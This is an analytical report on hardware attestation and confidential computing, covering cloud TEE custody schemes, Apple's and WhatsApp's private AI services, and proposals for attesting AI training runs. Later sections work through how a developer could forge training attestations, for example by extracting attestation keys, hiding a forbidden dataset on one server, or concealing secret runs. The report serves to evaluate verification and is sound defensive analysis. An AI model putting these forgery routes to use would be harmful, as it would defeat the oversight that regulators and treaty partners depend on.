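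Amazon's Nitro enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation and do not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's TEEs do. A Nitro attestation is a single document with a single chain of signatures that leads back to Amazon. Only Amazon can issue one, so a valid attestation also shows that the servers are Amazon's. It does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access to them.

| | Google Cloud with TDX | Microsoft Azure | AWS Nitro |
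|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the processor | Intel | Intel or AMD | Amazon |
| Who vouches for its custody | Google, through a public registry | Microsoft, through the virtual TPM's certificate | Amazon, in the same signed document |
| Memory encryption | Yes | Yes | No |
| What customers cannot check | How Google built the firmware | Whether the running paravisor matches the published code | Amazon's account of its own hardware and hypervisor |

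Customers of all three have to trust the provider's software as well as its guards. In an attack called BadAML, a malicious host passes configuration tables to a virtual machine as it starts. The tables contain code that the machine's kernel runs, and this code can read and change the memory that the TEE is supposed to protect. The *Physical integrity* review says Google published no signed reference values for these tables, so a customer could not tell a harmless table from a malicious one. An engineer could carry out this attack from a desk, so the guards would not notice it.

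### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Checking Google's registry and Microsoft's certificates requires separate software for each. In December 2025 Intel published a paper on Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a common format in which any owner of Intel servers can vouch for them. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains the procedure.

1. The provider records the permanent registration number of every processor it acquires in an inventory.
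2. When a server first starts, it generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which its owner can later reset. A manifest signed by Intel shows which processors the platform with that PIID contains.
3. The provider checks these processors against its inventory and signs an endorsement, which states that the platform with this PIID belongs to it.
4. The server's quotes carry the PIID. A relying party accepts a quote only if it also has a valid endorsement for the same PIID from a provider it trusts.

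A forger with a server at home fails at the last step because no trusted provider has endorsed his machine.

A platform ownership endorsement gives the relying party the owner's name but no information about the building or its guards. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel employees, leaves relying parties to decide whose signatures to believe. A cloud company or a provisioning service may sign on the owner's behalf. An unknown hosting company could therefore produce a correctly formed endorsement for servers in an unsecured building, so the scheme works best for owners who already have a reputation.

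An endorsement can also remain valid after the provider no longer holds the server. Bronk and colleagues provide no way to revoke a single endorsement, though an owner can revoke the certificate it signed with. They recommend short lifetimes, but Intel's tool sets a default of five years. A thief who stole a server one year into that period and never reset it could keep presenting it as a cloud machine for up to four more years. A dishonest provider could also sell endorsed servers to an accomplice without resetting them.

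Resetting a server gives it a new PIID, so its old endorsement no longer matches. That is enough if the server has only changed hands. But someone who has already extracted the old attestation key could presumably keep pairing forged quotes with the old endorsement until it expires or Intel revokes the old certificate. To detect this, a relying party would have to ask the provider for its current endorsements instead of accepting the one that arrives with the quote.

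POE was still at an early stage in 2026. Benny_Intel's post on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, announced a first tool that could only extract the identifiers from quotes and certificates. By July the draft standard referred to Intel software for generating and checking endorsements, but it was still a work in progress. The *Physical integrity* review suggests that hosting companies are waiting for Intel to build endorsements into the quote itself, since they would have to scrap anything they built before then. It reports no known equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

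### Data Center Execution Assurance

POE does not cover the software on the host machine. A provider could run a modified hypervisor on an endorsed server, and neither the quote nor the endorsement would show it. Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to cover the host software as well.

Proxy attacks were a particular concern. In these, an attacker runs a confidential virtual machine at home and rents a genuine server in a data centre. When a user asks for evidence of location, the attacker forwards the request to the rented server's TPM and returns its answer along with the home machine's quote. Both documents are genuine, but they come from different computers. DCEA links the two documents, which takes four steps on a rented physical server, where the tenant controls all the software.

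1. The server starts with an Intel feature that records hashes of the firmware, hypervisor and virtual TPM in the server's physical TPM. The data centre's owner has issued a certificate for that chip.
2. The TPM locks a signing key so that it works only while those hashes match approved software.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its own quote.
4. The user sends fresh nonces and receives the quote and a statement signed by the TPM. She checks that both refer to the same key and the same software.

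In the proxy attack, the quote from the attacker's home machine refers to a different TPM key from the one that signed the statement. The attacker can't move the data centre's key to that machine, because the TPM releases it only on a server that started with the approved software. Flashbots adds that a time limit on the answers would make a long detour noticeable.

Most customers rent virtual machines rather than whole servers, and the provider controls the virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues compare the virtual TPM's record of the loaded software with the record in the TDX quote, which the provider cannot alter. They acknowledge that this version gives a weaker guarantee because it depends on the provider running the virtual TPM honestly.

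Rezabek and colleagues proved DCEA secure in a formal model, assuming the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures. WireTap and TEE.fail made such forgery possible. With a stolen Intel key, an attacker could presumably write the rented server's TPM key and software hashes into a forged quote, so that the two documents agreed. The user would then have to check that the processor named in the quote's certificate belongs to the data centre, which she can do with POE or Google's registry. DCEA therefore works better with such a check than alone.

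DCEA exists as a prototype on Google Cloud. Providers would have to give customers access to the TPM and support the measured start. Flashbots expects some to refuse because this adds work and may expose internal details. The protocol does not yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that record software loaded after the virtual machine starts.

### The Proof of Cloud register

Proof of Cloud, the register that Phala and other blockchain projects support, is meant for hosts that don't vouch for their own machines. It shares its name with the DCEA paper but relies mainly on people. At its first level, witnesses confirm who has custody of a processor. The second level would add DCEA, and the third would add continuous monitoring. Only the first level was working when the *Physical integrity* review appeared. Because witnesses have to confirm each processor individually, the register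 is unlikely to be able to cover large fleets, according to the review.

On the day researchers published TEE.fail, Phala (2025) told customers that they did not need to do anything because its servers were in guarded data centres, and that anyone could use the Proof of Cloud register to confirm the location of every node. The review later found that people could not yet search the register, but could submit a quote through a website for Phala and another member, Nillion, to check. Phala may well have been right about its data centres, but its customers still had to trust the company's own claim.

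A witness's statement about where a processor is can also go out of date, because the provider could move the processor the morning after the visit.

| Scheme | Who signs | What a relying party learns | State in 2026 | Which insiders it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The server's owner, or someone acting for it | Who owns the machine, according to the signer | Draft standard and early tools | Whoever keeps the inventory, and anyone with access to the machines |
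| Data Center Execution Assurance | Intel certifies the processor and the data centre's owner certifies the TPM | That both are in one machine and, on a rented physical server, which host software it started with | Research prototype | Data-centre staff; for virtual machines, also the team that runs the virtual TPM |
| Proof of Cloud register | Witnesses | That a provider had the processor when the witnesses checked | First level only | The witnesses, and the provider's staff after they leave |

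Each scheme identifies who controls physical access to the servers, but none can stop that party from attaching an interposer. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider has little reason to do so, because it would lose more in business if discovered than it could gain. This argument is plausible for Google or Microsoft but less so for a small host that could close and reopen under another name.

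### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Operators of the largest services can choose their own data centres, so they do not wait for these schemes. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. It ran on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings, so Apple controlled the hardware from manufacture to daily operation. Flashbots points out that outsiders could not independently verify this chain of custody.

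Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists five requirements for the system. Servers must keep nothing after answering a request ("stateless computation"). The privacy promises must be enforced by technology, not by company policy alone. Staff must have no special access to a running server, even to fix a fault. Attackers must not be able to single out one user, and researchers must be able to check the software.

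In Apple's design, a phone encrypts its request only for servers whose software appears in a public log. To process one user's requests with altered software, Apple would therefore have to leave a log entry that researchers can find. The phone sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address from the servers.

Hiding users' identities limits what a physical attack can achieve. Suppose a technician attaches an interposer to one of 10,000 servers, and the system spreads requests evenly among them. If a user sends 1,000 requests, there is about a 10% chance that at least one reaches the compromised server, and the technician cannot raise that chance by targeting a particular user. On Secret Network, by contrast, a single compromised node exposed every user.

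On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, the first time the service would run in another company's data centres. On Google's servers, Intel TDX protects the main processor's work, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs run in confidential mode, and there is also a Google security chip, Titan (Lugani and Narjala, *Verifiable, private AI*, 2026). Titan anchors the root of trust, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Like DCEA, this arrangement combines evidence from the chip makers with evidence from the company that holds the machines. Google and Apple also wrote open-source software for the host, so researchers can examine a layer that is closed to them on many cloud services.

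After the move, Apple no longer has sole control of the hardware, and the new servers use TDX, whose attestation keys researchers have extracted with an interposer. But users gain some protection because the company that writes the software no longer guards the servers. An insider at Apple would need help from Google to attach such a device, and Google's technicians cannot change the software that phones accept.

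### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta has a harder case to make to its users. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, which also prevents Meta's AI models from summarising them. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which lets a phone send selected messages to a confidential virtual machine for tasks like summarising.

The protections around the enclave resemble Apple's. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address. Anonymous credentials show that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. An outside company keeps a log of the approved software's hashes, so Meta cannot quietly add a version that copies messages.

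Custody is the weaker part of the design. Meta owns WhatsApp, writes the software and runs the service, so it controls access to the servers even though the TEE is meant to protect users from it. The relay and the log help against an employee who wants to spy on a particular person or install altered software. They would not stop Meta's data-centre staff from attaching an interposer to a server and recording the data that passed through it. Signal's users are better protected against this because Signal rents its servers from Microsoft.

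### How far outsiders can test these services

Both consumer services have stronger defences than the permissionless networks that researchers broke, but a shorter record. Private Cloud Compute was about two years old in late 2026, and its Google version was only a few months old. The cheap attacks on Intel's server encryption took about four years to appear.

Researchers can look for errors in Apple's software, and Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* reports rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. But they cannot buy one of the servers in use, as researchers did with Secret Network, or take an interposer into Google's data centre. It helps a little that the servers use Intel and Nvidia chips, since researchers can buy the same models and attack them in a laboratory. Such a test could reveal a weakness in the chips, but not whether a technician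 could exploit it in the data centre.

Commissioned audits leave the same gap. Google's Confidential Space lets several organisations analyse their combined data without showing it to one another. When the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design of an early version, the review excluded side channels and attacks with physical access to the processor. NCC Group (2025) later assessed a version that uses TDX and can have its attestations checked by Intel instead of Google. Intel's check makes it harder for Google to approve an invalid attestation, but it does not reveal who has physical access to the server.

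### What users trust in the end

Someone who uses Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers trusts Apple to write sound software, Intel and Nvidia to make sound chips, and Google to keep everyone, including its own staff, away from the memory modules. A WhatsApp user trusts Meta with both the software and the servers. This trust is reasonable for most purposes, because a physical attack inside a large data centre would need several people to cooperate, and any of them might reveal it.

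A government order is harder for customers to notice. The *Physical integrity* review points to national security letters, with which US authorities demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. They issued more than 11,000 in 2023. Such a letter does not decrypt a TEE's memory, but the review raises the fear that governments could use legal pressure to make a provider tamper with the systems around it. The review also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks the technology's purpose is to make forced disclosure too expensive, and that it was a mistake to try to remove the need to trust the host.

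Spreading a service over several providers reduces the dependence on any one of them when users need to detect false results, but not when every provider holds the same secret. Suppose three providers in different countries each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If all three run the same calculation and a user compares the results, a false result goes unnoticed only if all three are compromised, a chance of about 0.01%. If all three hold the same secret, any one of them can leak it, so the chance of exposure rises from 5% with one provider to about 14% with three.

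## What the record implies for attested AI training

Apple and WhatsApp use attestation to reassure people whose data they process. An AI developer could use it to support its own claim about how it trained a model. The machines producing the attestation would often be in the developer's own buildings, so anyone relying on the claim would have to consider that the developer might be lying.

### The claim and who would rely on it

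A full training attestation would state that program P, with settings S and dataset D, used C GPU-hours to turn the starting weights W₀ into the finished weights W. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine what the model does.) The statement would contain hashes of P, S, D, W₀ and W, so the developer could publish it without revealing any of them.

A customer might want to know that the developer trained the model on licensed data. An auditor would want proof that the model she tested came from the training run the developer documented. A regulator might need to check that the run stayed below a legal limit on computation. Another state might ask for the same evidence under a treaty, with less reason to trust the developer or the developer's government.

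The hash of D shows whether two datasets are identical, not what they contain. Someone still has to inspect the data, or run an agreed test on them inside a TEE and have the result attested. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking that the developer did the training it declared from checking that the declared models, data and code follow the rules.

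### Proposals for checking training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme in which firmware on each AI chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer would keep a transcript of the run containing the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints. To test the transcript, an inspector would start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether the result came close to the next checkpoint.

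Shavit thought attestation might deter most developers from cheating but would not stop a well-resourced one with unlimited physical access to its chips, so he also proposed random inspections. If an owner of 100,000 H100 chips used some of them for a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run. Having the same chance of catching a run about a thirteenth of that size would take 771 inspections a year, because fewer chips would hold evidence of it.

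The inspections were also meant to reveal tampering, since Shavit expected most hardware attacks to leave visible damage on the chip. But an owner could presumably remove the interposers of 2025 before the inspector arrived, which weakens this assumption for the server's main processor. A GPU is harder to attack with an interposer because its memory is in the same package as the chip.

Baker and colleagues describe a more complete system in a working paper, not yet peer-reviewed, for the research institute RAND. AI chips would sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. A chip could also keep a secure count of the certificates it had issued, so that the developer could not quietly discard one. Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best" and doubt that current AI chips are secure enough. They also point out that a flaw in the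 chips could be expensive, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related scheme for testing models instead of training them. Its prototype ran safety benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter model inside an Amazon Nitro enclave. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and the statement goes into a public log. The prototype had to run on ordinary processors, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (units of text), compared with $2.61 on the same type of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Running without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave slightly more than doubled it again.

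### A small attested training run

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) attested actual training. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on one Nvidia H100 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine. The virtual machine hashed the model's design, the settings, the data and the finished weights. It then put these hashes and the GPU's report into the TDX quote.

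The data were the hard part. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the machine's owner controls. The owner could show one version to the program that hashes the data and another to the program that trains on them. To prevent this, the virtual machine hashes each record as the training program reads it. But training reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore multiply the hashes of the individual records:

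H(D) = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record number *i*, h is a hash function and q is a large prime. The product doesn't depend on the order in which the program reads the records. If the disk returns record 2 when the program requests record 3, the product contains h(d₂, 3) instead of h(d₃, 3) and no longer matches.

With the data on disk, training took 425 minutes instead of 401, or about 6% longer. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, the difference was about three seconds. Hashing a record took roughly 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the model, while the computation on each record took 43 milliseconds for GPT-2 and 311 for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. Hashing should therefore take up a smaller share of training time as models grow.

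These figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself, because TDX was on in both cases. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes that overhead as potentially substantial for training, since the system has to encrypt large amounts of data as they move in and out. The total overhead should therefore exceed 6%, but the GPT-2 experiment doesn't show by how much.

It also does not settle how to attest a training run across many servers, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of confidential computing, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer chips also encrypt the links between GPUs in one system. The largest training runs use thousands of chips, however, so someone still has to combine the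 attestations from many separate servers into one claim.

For older GPUs without a confidential mode, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes letting an untrusted GPU do the heavy computation while a small TEE on the main processor recomputes a random sample of its work. Sampling is reliable only when a large enough share of the steps is false. If the GPU's owner falsifies 1% of the steps and the TEE checks 300 at random, the chance that it misses all the false ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the owner falsifies only one step in a million, the chance is 99.97%.

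Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a formal proof tool. They assumed that the attestation key never leaves Intel's quoting enclave, and excluded physical attacks and swapped GPUs. However, researchers had already forged TDX quotes through physical attacks in 2025. The proof therefore does not cover a developer who attacks its own server.

### When the developer is the adversary

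Shavit describes the developer as a "covert adversary", one that would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply. Crust's storage operators are the closest parallel among the earlier deployments, since they too owned the machines and could profit from a false claim. But a Crust customer might eventually expose a false claim by asking for the missing file, while a false claim about training may never be tested that way.

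Like an AI developer, PowerDVD's customers owned the machines that were supposed to restrain them, but they had far less money, and pirated films can turn up in public. Secret Network's operators were in a similar position to the developer, except that they could exploit the system by reading other people's secrets, whereas a developer would do it by making false claims.

Signal and Apple's service on Google Cloud resemble attested training less, because another company guards their servers. This is also true of AI developers that rent servers from an independent cloud provider, but developers that train in their own data centres guard their own servers, as do cloud companies that also develop AI.

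The developer may also have written the program that the attestation measures. The errors V12 found in Signal's enclave code appear to have been accidental, but a dishonest developer could write a misleading program on purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of code that appears to train a model but instead overwrites the weights with values the developer computed beforehand and hid in the "data". A genuine processor would measure and run this program correctly, and the quote would be valid.

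In other ways a developer is easier to hold to account than an anonymous blockchain operator. It has a name and customers, and a court can seize its assets. It also employs many people who might report a fraud, which is why Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their main methods of verification.

### How the earlier failures carry over

| Failure in earlier systems | Equivalent in AI training | Past claims affected | What limits the damage |
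|---|---|---|---|
| Shared master secret | All servers use one key to sign their records or decrypt the training data | All records without an independent date; all data encrypted with the key | Separate keys for each server and each part of the data |
| Slow patches | A run continues for months on servers with a published flaw | Claims from any time when the developer could have used the flaw, possibly before it became public | Using the newest reference data; pausing at a checkpoint to patch and attest again |
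| Faulty attested code | The program lets the developer change data after hashing them, or does something other than what readers believe | All claims made with that version, whatever their date | Outside review of the code; repeating parts of the run |
| Extracted signing key | The developer signs statements about training that never happened | Claims that nobody can date to before the theft | A list of registered servers; an independent log; revocation |
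| Unproven location | The quote comes from a machine that did not do the training | Claims for which nobody recorded where the servers were | Custody endorsements from an independent party; inspections |
| Lost vendor support | Readers can no longer check old signatures or patch levels | Older claims, which may be true but which nobody can confirm | A dated archive of the quotes, checking data and code |

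The first failure is the easiest to avoid because training servers can sign with separate keys, whereas Secret Network's nodes all needed the same seed. But the servers still have to exchange results as they train, so each may hold a large part of the model, and separate signing keys don't keep that part secret.

Slow patches matter more for training than for a service that answers requests in seconds. A three-month run could begin and end within the year that Intel's default settings allow for patching, and the developer could use the published attack throughout. The verifier (the person or body checking the claim) can require the newest reference data, but then the developer must be willing to interrupt an expensive run to install patches.

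If the developer owns the data centre, someone else would need to sign the custody endorsement, because the developer's signature would only confirm that the party under suspicion has the servers. The signer could be an independent cloud company or an inspector who controls access to the machines. Without such an endorsement, a developer could combine a forged quote with a genuine Nvidia report from another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did.

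### A cluster of 1,000 servers

Suppose a developer says it trained a model for 90 days on 1,000 servers, and every server signs a daily statement about its work. The developer owns the servers, and each has one attestation key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives 45 minutes as the upper limit for the WireTap attack. Assume that extracting each key takes that long and that every attempt succeeds. These assumptions are only illustrative, since the researchers attacked individual machines, not a whole data centre.

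If the verifier accepts a quote from any genuine chip and does not look for duplicates, one stolen key can sign quotes for all 1,000 servers. The forgery takes 45 minutes. The verifier could easily detect it, because each of Intel's newer certificates identifies a particular machine and all the forged quotes would carry the same certificate.

Requiring 1,000 different machines forces the developer to steal 1,000 keys, but the developer could take them from any suitable servers, including ones that never trained anything. Registering the servers before the run forces the developer to extract the keys of those particular machines. At 45 minutes per key, one team would need 750 hours, or about 31 days of continuous work. Ten teams could finish in 75 hours, and their equipment would cost less than $10,000.

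Registration therefore makes the forgery a thousand times slower, but not expensive for a large developer. If each server is out of use for 45 minutes, the cluster loses about 0.03% of its working time over the 90 days. The need for more people may be a bigger obstacle. If the ten teams have two members each, and each member independently has a 5% chance of reporting the fraud, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. A developer willing to take longer could reduce that risk by giving the whole job to one loyal technician.

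The 750-hour figure also applies only to forging the whole run. A developer that really trains the model on 1,000 servers but wants to hide one forbidden dataset might send all of that data to a single server and forge only that server's statements, which again takes 45 minutes of extraction. Whether the other servers could detect this depends on how the system combines the servers' statements, a problem that Chantasantitam and colleagues left open. Registering every server therefore protects a claim about the total amount of computation better than a claim that certain data were not used.

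A dated log limits how many statements a key theft can put in doubt. Suppose an independent organisation receives the statements every day and publishes them with the date, collecting 90,000 over 90 days. If the developer starts stealing keys on day 61, it can forge new statements but cannot add them to the log under earlier dates. The 60,000 statements from the first 60 days therefore cannot have been forged with the stolen keys, and only the other 30,000 need further evidence, whereas without a log all 90,000 would be in doubt.

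| | Statements from days 1 to 60 | Statements from days 61 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent log, theft known to start on day 61 | 60,000 preserved | 30,000 in doubt |
| Independent log, date of theft unknown | In doubt if the developer could have stolen the keys earlier | In doubt |
| No independent log | 60,000 in doubt | 30,000 in doubt |

The second row is more likely if the developer is the thief, because it had the servers from the beginning and has no reason to reveal when it attacked them. The log would then prove only that the developer had made each claim by a certain date. This still prevents the developer from inventing a cleaner history two years later, when a court or regulator asks questions.

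The final weights are also the part of the claim that readers care about most, and they appear only on day 90. A theft on day 61 puts them in doubt even if the developer was honest for the first 60 days. An inspector could start from the checkpoint logged on day 60 and repeat parts of the last 30 days. This would be easier if the developer had to log a hash of its data and settings before training, as Shavit suggests, because the developer could not then change its plan to fit a forged result. But a developer cannot commit in advance to data that do not exist yet, such as the training data a model generates during reinforcement learning.

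### Repeating the work with independent operators

A verifier could avoid depending on one developer's hardware by having other operators repeat the training. The *Physical integrity* review explains that this strengthens integrity, because one honest operator can expose a false result, but weakens secrecy, because every operator needs the data and model and could leak them. The gain in integrity would be smaller if all the operators used the same make of processor, because one attack might work on all of them.

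Repeating an entire training run would also multiply its cost. Shavit's method of repeating short stretches is much cheaper, but small differences in how hardware calculates make two honest runs gradually diverge, so the verifier has to accept any result within a certain distance of the original. When Shavit wrote about this test, other researchers had already found ways to fool early versions of it, and he expected that building a method to withstand a determined developer would take considerable further work.

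Sampling does not solve the secrecy problem either. To repeat a stretch of training, an operator needs the checkpoint at its start, which is a complete copy of the model at that point. Someone who checks the last stretch therefore receives an almost finished model, which is usually what the developer most wants to protect.

Shavit proposes running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides have approved and that is disconnected from the outside world. The developer can make sure only the verdict leaves the cluster, and the verifier can make sure the computers work as they should. This protects the model, but the two sides must agree on the hardware and guard it together. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. They acknowledge that one broken TEE would then be enough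 to leak the model and the test data.

### The case for attestation, and against relying on it alone

Attestation is still much better than an unsupported statement. To falsify an attested claim, a developer has to attack its own hardware or write deceptive code that survives review, rather than just edit a document. Either method takes planning, and other people will know about it. This may well be enough to deter a company that is tempted to exaggerate but unwilling to organise a fraud.

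Attestation can also catch honest mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues mention mixed-up audit results and the accidental release of the wrong version of a model. Comparing a released model's hash with the one in its training record would reveal the second mistake. Large companies produce many versions of a model, so such mistakes may be more common than deliberate forgery, though nobody appears to have counted either.

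The added cost of attestation seems modest for a developer that already uses confidential computing for other reasons, such as protecting its weights from theft. It is less clear that attestation would be worth the cost to a developer that would have to adopt confidential computing just for this purpose.

The case against relying on attestation alone is strongest when a developer has a great deal to gain from lying. A regulator who accepts a valid quote as final and stops asking other questions could make lying easier, because the developer would need to defeat only one system, perhaps for a few thousand dollars. The forged quote would look the same as a genuine one.

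Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification, of which security features in the chips are only one. Other layers could use devices outside the chips to record network traffic or power use, or rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. If attestation missed 50% of violations and staff interviews missed 60%, 30% would escape both, provided their failures were independent. Baker and colleagues also allow that existing chip features might be secure enough, but attacks published since then make this less likely where the developer has physical access to the chips.

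Attestation with a dated log and outside review of the code may be enough for a company to assure ordinary customers, because the gain from cheating is limited and the company's reputation is at stake. Rival states would be reckless to rely on the same measures for a treaty without inspections or another independent source of evidence.

### Training that nobody reported

Even an unforgeable attestation would describe only the training that the developer chose to report. Shavit points out that a company could publish hashes of its training transcripts and still train other models in secret.

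Unreported training can also happen before or after an attested run. If the starting weights W₀ came from an earlier run, the attestation doesn't cover how the developer produced them. The verifier can ask for a record of that run too, or require a random starting point. After the attested run, the developer could train the model further and release the later version. Schnabl and colleagues' system can reveal this, because it also attests which model answered a user's request, and the user can compare that model's hash with the one in the record.

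A separate, secret run on the same servers is harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the computation recorded in the certificates with the total the cluster could have performed. If each of the 1,000 servers in the example has eight GPUs, the cluster provides 17.28 million GPU-hours over 90 days. If the certificates account for 95% of these, 864,000 GPU-hours remain unexplained. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the rate Shavit uses for an H100, that is enough time for up to 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about ten times his figure for training GPT-3, so a 5% error in the accounting could conceal the training of a substantial model.

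This comparison works only for clusters the verifier knows about. A developer with a secret data centre can leave attestation switched off there and still publish genuine quotes from its official one. To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory onwards and use inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence.
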